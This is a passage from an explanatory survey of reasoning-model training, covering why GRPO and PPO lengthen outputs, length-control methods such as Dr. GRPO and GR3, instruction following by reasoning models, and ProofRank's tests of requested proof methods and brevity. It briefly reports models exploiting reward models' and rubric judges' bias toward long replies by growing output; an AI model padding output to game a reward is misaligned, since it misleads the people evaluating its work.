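G is the number of attempts, and Lᵢ is the length of attempt i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t in attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than ε away from 1, which keeps each update small.

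Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, point out that giving every token in an attempt the same advantage skips a usual step in reinforcement learning, working out which actions deserve credit. They blame the growth in length on this equal sharing combined with the factor 1/Lᵢ.

Suppose two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −1, which is divided equally among each attempt's tokens. If the first is 100 tokens long, each token gets a penalty of 0.01. If the second is 400 tokens long, each gets only 0.0025, so the update discourages its wording a quarter as strongly. Among right attempts, dividing by length favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more encouragement. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO therefore tends to favour shorter output when it trains only on right attempts, and longer output when it trains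 only on wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), replaces Lᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong attempts gets a penalty of 0.001, so the total penalty is 0.4 for the longer attempt and 0.1 for the shorter one. Dr. GRPO also no longer divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

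They tested the correction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Output got longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Under GRPO, it kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. The flaw therefore explains some of the growth, but the early growth under Dr. GRPO must have another cause. Longer working may have helped the model solve more problems.

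The same flaw affects some implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's formula doesn't divide by the response's length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer and accuracy doesn't improve.

### Another explanation for the growth

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer attempt's smaller penalty per token applies to more tokens. In the example above, the total penalty is 1 for both attempts (100 × 0.01 and 400 × 0.0025).

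Their explanation concerns the special token that ends a response. After a wrong attempt, the training update makes that token less likely at the point where the model stopped, so the model is more likely to keep writing next time, while after a right attempt the update makes stopping there more likely. The update also changes the probability of every other token, but this should matter less for length, because a model in the middle of a sentence is unlikely to stop anyway. The argument doesn't show how strong these effects on length are.

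The two explanations are compatible. GRPO also divides the penalty on the ending token by the response's length, so it discourages stopping after 100 tokens four times as strongly as stopping after 400. Dr. GRPO removes that difference but still discourages stopping after a wrong answer, which may be another reason output grew early in Liu and colleagues' corrected runs.

For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues show that the average loss, which training tries to reduce, is roughly proportional to:

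−R / (T(1 − λ))

T is the length of the response, and R is the reward minus the model's estimate of it just before the end. The setting λ, usually 0.95, controls how quickly credit fades for tokens further from the end. If R is −1, the loss is about 0.2 for a 100-token response and 0.05 for a 400-token one, so the loss for a wrong answer is smaller when the answer is longer.

However, the T in this formula comes from averaging the loss over the response, which Liu and colleagues identified as a mistake. If PPO summed the losses instead, the main term would be about 20 at either length. The derivation therefore supports Liu and colleagues' diagnosis more than Fatemi and colleagues' objection suggests.

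### Why the measurements disagree

On grade-school problems, GRPO hardly changed the length of a small model's answers. In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model after 100 steps of GRPO with the same model much later in training. Right answers averaged 212 tokens both times, and wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. Liu and colleagues predicted that wrong answers would get longer, but this increase is only 5% and could be chance, because the researchers measured 100 problems and the model probably got only about 20 wrong. The comparison also misses any change during the first 100 steps.

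GRPO had a far larger effect in the opposite direction in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings, rewarding it for choosing the right option and using the required format. Over 400 steps, its output shrank almost to nothing, while its accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, from 65.2% to 75.2% on one of them. In a published example, the model's whole explanation for a wrong choice is one sentence that repeats the option it chose.

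Many of these questions depend on hearing the recording correctly, and the model only has to pick from a few options. Long reasoning may therefore add little, which fits the evidence in the previous section that reasoning can shrink when a model can answer directly.

The effect of training on length also depends on how often the model fails. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. On every set, with both PPO and GRPO, its output became shorter as its accuracy rose. They then used olympiad problems that it never solved. With PPO, the loss fell as responses grew longer, which their formula predicts, but with GRPO responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

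The collapse follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If k of N attempts are right, the advantages are:

Right attempts: √((N − k)/k)

Wrong attempts: −√(k/(N − k))

If two of eight attempts are right, GRPO gives each right attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still affects training, and Fatemi and colleagues think this penalty is smaller for short outputs. Training on impossible problems can therefore lengthen output under PPO and shorten it under GRPO.

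A single training run can shorten a model's output on one benchmark and lengthen it on another. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Its average output fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens on the 2024 AIME but rose from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems.

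Failure can't be the whole explanation, because the model fails far more often on AIME, where its output got shorter. Right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, so higher accuracy alone would reduce the average length. But Fatemi and colleagues found that the same starting model's right AIME answers were about 7,600 tokens shorter than its wrong ones, so the improvement in accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1% would save only about 360 tokens, a sixth of the actual reduction. The model also began with very long traces, so it could probably drop a lot of text without losing accuracy.

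The division by length doesn't clearly explain the growth in output length on MATH500 either. The GRPO formula that Li and colleagues give does not divide by length, although their code may. The growth could still come from training that discourages the model from stopping after a wrong answer.

Fatemi and colleagues see a link between concision and accuracy because right answers were shorter on average than wrong ones. On MATH500, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,204 tokens when right and 10,436 when wrong. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions and cause more mistakes, so these averages don't show that shortening a given solution would make it more likely to be right.

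### Preference training also makes replies longer

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, which writes no separate reasoning trace, so the token counts measure the text a user would receive. After GRPO training, the average reply on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

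Li and colleagues attribute the growth to reward models' bias towards long replies. Longer replies were not always better, as the smaller Qwen3-4B showed most clearly. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, its replies grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Rewards based on a judge's criteria can have the same effect. In another version of the audio experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each response against a list of criteria for good reasoning, and the model was rewarded for meeting them as well as for the right answer. Without a length penalty, its output grew without levelling off, since a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. The opposite happened in the same experiment when the reward covered only the answer and its format.

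### Controlling length during training

One way to stop the growth in length is to subtract a length penalty from the reward, but a model can then increase its reward by writing less, even when its answer is wrong. If all attempts at a problem fail, their rewards differ only by the penalty, so GRPO trains the model to write shorter wrong answers. Li and colleagues found that such penalties quickly shortened the output but lowered the task reward.

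Their method, GR3, multiplies the reward instead:

New reward = original reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers attempts at the same problem, so a hard problem that needs long solutions gets a larger allowance. With their setting of α = 0.33, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75. A right answer half that length gets 0.86, and one twice that length gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets zero at any length.

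If α is too large, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of a good answer. Li and colleagues therefore chose the largest value that almost always gave a top-scoring answer of average length an advantage of at least zero. When they tried α = 1, output became much shorter but the model improved little.

GR3 prevented almost all the growth in Qwen3-8B's chat replies without lowering the score.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
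|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

During GR3 training, replies first grew, then shrank once the reward stabilized. The extra 1,165 tokens in the average GRPO reply on Arena-Hard-Auto evidently weren't needed for a high score. Some may still have been useful to readers, since nobody checked how much was padding.

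Subtracting a length penalty can also work when the penalty is small and another reward encourages good reasoning. Yu, Feng and colleagues added such a penalty to their criteria-based reward, which kept the audio model's output stable and raised its accuracy on the main benchmark from 77.2% to 78.0%. With a slightly stronger penalty, accuracy was again 77.2%.

### How much of the trace can go?

Li and colleagues also compared GR3 with four published models trained mainly to write shorter traces. All began from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

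| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |
| AdaptThink | 51.5% | 11,070 | 90.6% | 2,011 |
| LC-R1 | 47.9% | 7,548 | 89.1% | 1,546 |
| Laser | 51.7% | 4,931 | 92.4% | 1,580 |
| DLER | 49.5% | 3,272 | 93.2% | 1,650 |

On MATH500, three of the models used 56% to 60% fewer tokens than the starting model and were slightly more accurate. On AIME, GR3 used 40% fewer tokens and gained 7.7 points, while Laser used 63% fewer and lost 0.7, and DLER used 75% fewer and lost 2.9. Laser and DLER scored 5.4 and 7.6 points below the GRPO model, which was trained for accuracy. It therefore seems harder to shorten output on hard problems without losing accuracy, although AIME has only 30 questions and the published models' training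 differed in more than how it treated length.

The results for code were similar, but GR3 didn't always match GRPO's scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 with GR3, using 7,504 tokens, and 42.4 with GRPO, using 10,956. GR3 used 32% fewer tokens, and the 0.8-point difference in scores could be noise.

How training shortens a trace can matter as much as how much it removes. In a separate comparison after 800 training steps, Li and colleagues tried a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens and a penalty on right answers that were long for their group. On MATH500, traces averaged 1,438 tokens with the limit and 1,349 with the penalty, but accuracy was 86.5% with the limit and only 76.0% with the penalty. The penalty did better on AIME, with 41.4% accuracy and traces of 9,544 tokens, while the limit cut accuracy to 32.5% and traces to 3,419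 tokens. The limit removed working that hard problems needed, and the penalty encouraged shallow reasoning on easier ones.

Fatemi and colleagues shortened traces without a length penalty by giving two models a second round of PPO training on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. This cut traces by 37% to 63% on three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six mathematics comparisons, although they describe it in the abstract as maintained or even enhanced. Overall average accuracy rose only because both models did much better on a set of multiple-choice science questions.

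These accuracy figures measure only whether the final answer is right, so they would not reveal missing steps. Li and colleagues warn against cutting too much where people rely on the full trace to verify an answer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the savings may be smaller for newer models already trained to reason efficiently.

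## Do models trained to reason still follow instructions and use the requested method?

In experiments from 2025, training a model to reason better usually made it slightly worse at following instructions about form, such as a ban on commas. Models mostly ignored instructions about their reasoning traces. By 2026, the strongest models could usually prove a result using the method a user asked for, and researchers had found ways to train models to follow instructions with little or no loss of accuracy.

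Instructions can constrain the surface form of a response, the reasoning trace, or the method, and a model can be good at following one kind and poor at another. For example, someone who wants a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² might ask for fewer than 100 words and no commas, which a program can check without understanding the proof. They might also ask the model to reason in French, which constrains the trace and not the final response. Or they might ask for a proof by induction, which is harder to check and is the only one of these requests that changes the mathematics the model has to do.

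### Constraints on the response

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts that each combine a maths problem with one to three constraints on how the response is written. The problems range from grade-school exercises to AIME competition problems. The 15 constraints cover length, language and keywords, formatting, and how the response begins or ends. For example, a response may need to be all in lowercase, contain exactly three bullet points, or end with the words "Any other questions?" The main score, compliance, is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint, whether or not the mathematics is right.

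Of the 23 open reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B had the highest compliance with the constraints, at 50.7%. The constraints also lowered math accuracy for 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without constraints and 64.3% with them.

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers trained each of four small Qwen2.5 models in four ways. One version learned from 18,000 worked solutions by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Another learned from the same solutions and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The other two had only reinforcement learning, one of them with a small bonus for marking off its reasoning with special tags.

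| Starting model | Measure | Before | Worked solutions | Solutions, then RL | RL only | RL with tag bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Compliance | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| | Maths accuracy | 1.2% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Compliance | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| | Maths accuracy | 13.6% | 23.1% | 32.8% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Compliance | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
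| | Maths accuracy | 18.9% | 14.4% | 24.7% | 24.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Compliance | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| | Maths accuracy | 20.7% | 29.1% | 40.7% | 32.6% | 32.7% |

Maths accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 trained versions, and compliance fell in 15. Most of the falls are small enough to be due to chance. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 41 compliant responses to between 33 and 36. Qwen2.5-7B fell more clearly, from 67 compliant responses to 33 after training on worked solutions and 44 after reinforcement learning alone. The consistent direction is some evidence that training reduces compliance, but the 16 versions are not independent tests because they share four starting models and one set of prompts.

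None of the starting models complied with more than 16% of the prompts, so their compliance could not fall much. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning training did not teach these models to follow instructions, but it cannot show how much compliance would fall in a chatbot that already follows instructions well.

Across the 23 finished models, those that solved more problems without constraints tended to comply more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. This contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply. Exceptions include Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which solved 65.5% of the problems but had a compliance of only 15.5%. Qwen3-1.7B solved slightly fewer, 62.4%, but complied about twice as often.

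Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning causes failures by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. When they made a 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it tried to stop, it met fewer constraints. Adding "Wait" and then repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning trace raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its maths accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as modest. The experiment did not test the repetition alone, so the extra "Wait" may have caused some of the loss.

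### When reasoning gets in the way

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning before answering, without any new training, by giving 15 models the same instructions with and without a request to think step by step. The instructions came from two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple constraints, such as a minimum word count, and ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another.

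Step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of constraints met for all but one model on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

The researchers read more than 1,500 cases to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped models follow instructions about precise structure and unusual wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or broke a rule by adding something helpful, such as an English translation in a response meant to be entirely in another language.

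In one example, the user asked the model to repeat the request and then give a name for a fashion company in double angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not repeat the request when it answered without reasoning, but it followed both instructions after reasoning. In its reasoning trace it had favoured the name "Cipher", but its response proposed "Thread".

To explain the failures, Li and colleagues measured attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If C is the set of tokens that state the constraints and aⱼ is the weight on token j, then:

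Constraint attention = (1/|C|) Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

The attention weight on the constraints, averaged over the model's layers and the tokens of the answer, was usually lower after reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell further when reasoning had led the model to break a constraint. But attention weights add up to 1 across all the earlier text, so a long reasoning trace would tend to lower the weight on the constraints even if the reasoning did no harm. The comparison between successes and failures is better evidence, but it does not show that lost attention caused the failures.

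Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance, which seems to contradict MathIF. Comparisons across prompts can mislead because harder prompts tend to produce longer reasoning. The "Wait" experiment avoids this problem by varying reasoning length on the same prompts, but it covers only one small model on grade-school problems.

The researchers tested four remedies: showing the model corrected examples, asking it to review its answer, letting it decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to decide. The classifier was the most reliable and improved nearly every model compared with always reasoning. But 10 of the 13 models with published IFEval results scored higher with no reasoning than with the classifier, although the classifier's scores come from only half the prompts. Reviewing the answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 57.7%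 to 74.3%, well above its 63.6% without reasoning, but lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.

### Rewarding instructions as well as answers

Later reasoning models followed instructions better. *The Instruction Gap* (January 2026) counted 1,061 broken instructions for DeepSeek-R1 and 812 for o4-mini, and reported that GPT-5 did substantially better than either. Another model did very well without extra reasoning, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

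Fu and colleagues' reward gave no credit for meeting a constraint, but a developer can easily add it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose reinforcement learning rewards correct maths answers, code that passes every test, and responses that satisfy constraints a program can check. This reward still depends only on the result, which now includes whether the response meets those constraints.

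Training a model to follow instructions can also improve its mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B using only instruction-following prompts, with another language model marking each response against a checklist. The model's IFEval score rose substantially, and it gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 to 4.3 on the 2024 AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 points. These gains are small, but they suggest that a model can get better at following instructions without losing mathematical ability.

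### Constraints on the reasoning trace

Instructions about the reasoning trace may matter a great deal to someone who pays for every token or has to audit the working, though a user who never sees the trace may not care what language it is in. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, each with an instruction about the trace. The instruction was to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, use JSON, write in capitals or avoid commas.

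On average, the models followed instructions about their reasoning traces 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the response. The best model, Qwen3-235B, complied 78.7% of the time in its responses and 25.0% in its traces. No model wrote its trace in JSON or in capitals when asked, but DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language.

Some of the successes were probably luck. The researchers set the word limit so that GPT-OSS-120B would meet it about 20% of the time without any instruction. Traces also complied less often on harder sets of questions. The correlation between compliance and accuracy averaged 0.78 across models, but each model's correlation was calculated from only five sets.

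Telling a model that its reasoning trace had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points. Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 corrected examples, which raised compliance from 11% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

Newer models vary widely in how often they follow trace instructions. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) tested a different set of these instructions in *The First Few Tokens Matter* and found that GLM-5.2 complied about half the time by default, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B complied less than a tenth of the time.

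Targeted training can nearly eliminate the problem on familiar instructions. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote a trace, and an editor, either a program or another language model, found the first place where it broke the instruction. The editor replaced a token or two, and Qwen3-32B continued from there. For example, if the model began reasoning in English instead of Chinese, as instructed, the editor supplied a Chinese opening. Training then made the replacement tokens more likely and penalized other changes to the model's writing.

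When the researchers kept collecting new mistakes during training, compliance on ReasonIF rose from 13% to 97%. Accuracy fell from 96% to 95% on the same questions and from 61% to 59% on the harder IMO-AnswerBench. Reinforcement learning that rewarded or penalized whole traces reached only 64% compliance and lowered accuracy on the ReasonIF questions to 91%.

Yakovleva and colleagues removed the trace instructions before measuring accuracy, so these figures show that the model kept its mathematical ability, but not that it reasons equally well while following such instructions. The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of instruction, where compliance rose from 2% to 34%. A version trained on a fixed collection of edits did worse on ReasonIF, at 87%, but reached 68% on the new instructions.

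### Asking for a particular method

A requested method can matter more than any formatting rule. A student preparing for an exam on induction needs a proof by induction, and a sixth-grader cannot follow a geometry proof that uses complex numbers. An examiner testing circle theorems would give little credit for the coordinate proofs that models wrote for the triangle problem in an earlier section, even though their answer of 100° is right.

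ProofRank tests this with 445 adaptivity requests. To meet one, a model must give a correct proof that uses the requested technique. The table compares models' ordinary accuracy on all 382 problems with the share of requests they met.

| Model | Accuracy | Requests met | Adaptivity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 90.8% | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 77.7% | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 75.2% | 1431 |
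| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 58.0% | 1314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 52.1% | 1264 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.5% | 29.2% | 1067 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 39.6% | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 27.2% | 1049 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 21.6% | 999 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 40.9% | 1168 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 25.2% | 1031 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 24.5% | 1025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 22.9% | 1011 |

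The ratings make the differences between models look small because two models tie whenever both meet a request or both fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's 135-point lead over GPT-5.4, for example, implies that it wins only about 58% of comparisons. The share of requests met is easier to interpret.

Adaptivity has a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, but much of this follows from the definition:

Share of requests met = share of proofs that are correct × share of correct proofs that use the method

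Suppose one model proves 80 of 100 theorems and uses the requested method in half of those proofs, meeting 40 requests. Another proves only 40 but uses the method in 90% of them, so it meets 36. The first model ranks higher on adaptivity, although the second is much better at following the request. If all models used the requested method in the same share of their correct proofs, adaptivity would be proportional to the number of correct proofs.

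The ratio of a model's share of requests met to its ordinary accuracy is a rough estimate of how often it can use the requested technique on a problem it can solve. This ratio is 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% for GPT-5.4, 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 55% for Kimi K2.5. But it is 104% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 119% for Step-3.5-Flash, and a true share can't exceed 100%. The two measures don't cover the same set of problems, because the requests include only 237 of them and count some several times, once for each requested technique. Naming a technique known to work may also give the model a useful hint.

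The equation above gives a safer estimate. No model can get more than 100% of its proofs right, so the share of correct proofs that use the requested method must be at least as high as the share of requests met. If the judge is right, at least 90.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct proofs use the method. For Kimi K2.5 the minimum is only 29.2%, which is too low to show whether the model ignored the requested methods or tried them and failed.

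Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many requests they meet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met a share of requests 17 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash did, and Step-3.5-Flash met more than Kimi K2.5 despite solving far fewer problems. The models ranked in the same order on adaptivity when Petrov and colleagues kept only the problems that most models had solved, which left 77 requests. This suggests that the differences don't come only from which models can solve the hardest problems.

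The judge probably makes these scores somewhat too high. Petrov and colleagues estimated its accuracy at 91% by comparing its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and settling the 14 disagreements by hand. The judge was wrong in nine of them, apparently giving credit when the requested technique had failed before another method produced the proof, or had played only a minor part. GPT-5.4 was too strict in the other five, for example when a proof used the technique without naming it. Nobody checked the 86 cases where the two agreed.

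The methods a model uses by default are a poor guide to what it can do on request. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.42 distinct methods over four attempts at a problem, but when Petrov and colleagues asked for several methods in a single response, it averaged 3.05, the most of any model they tested. Across models, adaptivity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the variety of methods produced on request, but only 0.13 with the variety produced by default.

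### Do the findings conflict?

MathIF's training experiment seems to suggest that better reasoning makes models worse at following instructions, while ProofRank's most accurate models are the best at using a requested method. But the MathIF experiment compared small models before and after training that rewarded only mathematics, whereas ProofRank compared finished models, whose developers had probably also trained them to follow instructions. Among the finished models MathIF tested, those better at mathematics also tend to follow instructions better.

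The requests in MathIF and ProofRank differ too. Better reasoning does little to help a model avoid commas, but it can help the model carry out an unfamiliar proof. ProofRank also counts a request as met only if the proof is correct, while MathIF gives credit for a wrong answer in the right format.

Measuring compliance separately from ability requires looking only at problems a model can already solve. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) does this for simpler tasks, using instructions that reverse the usual goal. The smallest models nearly always gave the usual answer, even on questions they were clearly able to answer. Larger models followed the reversed instruction more often, with most of the change between 4 and 9 billion parameters.

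Researchers could settle the question for proofs with a similar experiment. They would test one model before and after reasoning training, and record separately whether each proof was valid and whether it used the requested method.

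## How much accuracy is lost when a model is asked for another style or format?

Asking a model for another style or format sometimes has no effect on accuracy and sometimes lowers it by more than 30 percentage points. In ProofRank, a mild request for shorter proofs lowered the median model's accuracy by 5.5 points and a strong request lowered it by 10.9, while requests about calculation or the difficulty of the ideas lowered it by about 2 points or less. Much of the loss from brevity probably occurs because the model leaves steps out of the written proof, even though it has found the answer. Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls when a model has to answer in a format such as JSON, which puts data in labelled fields that a program can read, but they mostly agree that letting the model reason first and format afterwards is the remedy.

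### Asking for a different kind of proof

Petrov and colleagues reran ProofRank with prompts that each pushed one quality in a chosen direction. They used 11 of their 13 models, because xAI had retired Grok 4.1 Fast and more than 70% of their requests to Step-3.5-Flash failed. Four prompts each added one instruction to the standard prompt, such as to prefer well-known methods or to write out every computation. Two more asked for brevity, one mildly and one strongly. They rated the new proofs against the original models' ratings, which they held fixed, and again compared only correct proofs.

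| Request | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler ideas | +66 | −1.8 points | −14.7 points |
| More sophisticated ideas | −262 | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Brevity, mild | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Brevity, strong | +1,114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

With a gain of 634 points, the model's new proof should be more concise than its ordinary one about 83% of the time. With a gain of 1,114 points, it should be more concise 94% of the time. The mild request therefore achieves much of the gain in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy.

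Some models can be brief with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-5.4 gained 1,170 points from the mild request, more than the median model gained from the strong one, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, lost the most accuracy under the strong request, dropping from 93.4% to 61.7%, or about 121 of the 382 problems.

The requested style did not cause all of these changes. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13.4 points both when asked for less calculation and when asked for more, and Gemini 3 Flash gained accuracy under all six prompts. When a model's accuracy changes the same way under opposite instructions, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in how its provider ran it between experiments. One way to allow for this is to compare each model's brevity results with its average under the other four requests. The median loss from brevity then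 falls to about 1 point for the mild prompt and 8.5 for the strong one. This correction would also remove any loss that all style requests share, but it suggests that 5.5 points is too high an estimate for mild brevity.

Models also follow the same request to different degrees. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), one instruction to answer briefly shortened large models' responses by 60% and small models' by 15%. In ProofRank, the models whose conciseness rose most under the strong prompt tended to lose the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Eleven models are too few to be sure of this pattern, but it would help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, whose conciseness rating rose the most, lost so much accuracy.

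Asking for four substantially different solutions in one response lowered accuracy by a median of 11.0 points. The average number of distinct methods rose from 1.78 to 2.39, while the average number of correct solutions out of four fell from 2.20 to 1.73. This request changes the task as well as the style, because a model that solves a problem four separate times can use its best method each time, but here it must also use its second, third and fourth choices. GPT-5.4 fell only slightly, from 3.51 correct solutions to 3.34, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 1.55 to 0.65.

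### Wrong answers or missing steps?

A proof can fail ProofRank's filter because its final answer is wrong or because it leaves out a necessary step. For the rook problem from an earlier section, a very short proof might go straight from the fact that every rook inside the border leaves a border square empty to the conclusion that the board holds at most 8,096 rooks. That answer is right, so the proof would pass the answer check, but it should fail the completeness check because it never shows that two inner rooks can't share the same empty square, which the bound depends on.

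Petrov and colleagues blame omissions like this for the loss of accuracy in short proofs, because they found that models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. They do not report how many of the short proofs failed each check, but other details of the experiment suggest that omissions account for much of the loss.

The request for a concise proof is unlikely to have left GPT-5.6 Sol unable to find the answers to 121 problems. All the models could reason in a hidden trace before writing, and only the proof had to be concise. Under the four requests that didn't concern length, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

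The mild brevity prompt keeps the standard instructions to make the proof self-contained and show every computation, but the strong one drops them and asks only that each step be "carefully explained and documented". The published instructions for the completeness check still tell the judge that the model received the full list of instructions, and that a skipped step should be treated as one the model couldn't derive. Part of the loss measured with the strong prompt may therefore come from judging proofs by instructions the model wasn't given.

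The strong prompt also omits the instruction to put the final answer in a box. The answer check fails any solution without a clear final answer, so a few losses may be due to how the answer was presented.

The accuracy figures may also understate how many short proofs are incomplete. In most of its known errors on ordinary proofs, the filter accepted a proof with a missing step, and it may do so as often with short proofs.

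How much is lost therefore depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants only the number of rooks may lose almost nothing by asking for brevity. An expert may be able to supply the missing steps, but a student who can't has lost the proof. Counting the short proofs that pass the answer check alone would show how large each kind of loss is, and the two-stage filter makes them easy to count.

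### Do the rankings survive?

Model rankings mostly stay the same when every model gets the same request. For five of the six prompts, the rank correlation with the models' order under the standard prompt was between 0.79 and 0.94, and most swaps were between models that had been close under that prompt. The correlation was lower, at 0.57, for the request for more sophisticated ideas. The models' ratings for cognitive simplicity were already close together under the standard prompt, so small changes could reorder them.

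When strongly told to be brief, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a conciseness rating of 1,432, about the same as Kimi K2.5 under the standard prompt. But when all the models received the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the wordiest by more than 500 points. Asking for brevity can therefore make a wordy model much more concise, but the same request will usually get a shorter proof from a model that is already concise.

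The order changed almost completely when models had to give several methods in one response, with a rank correlation of only 0.07.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Software that uses a model's output often needs it in a fixed format. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, or enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format's rules. At each step, the model assigns a probability P(t) to every possible next token t. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

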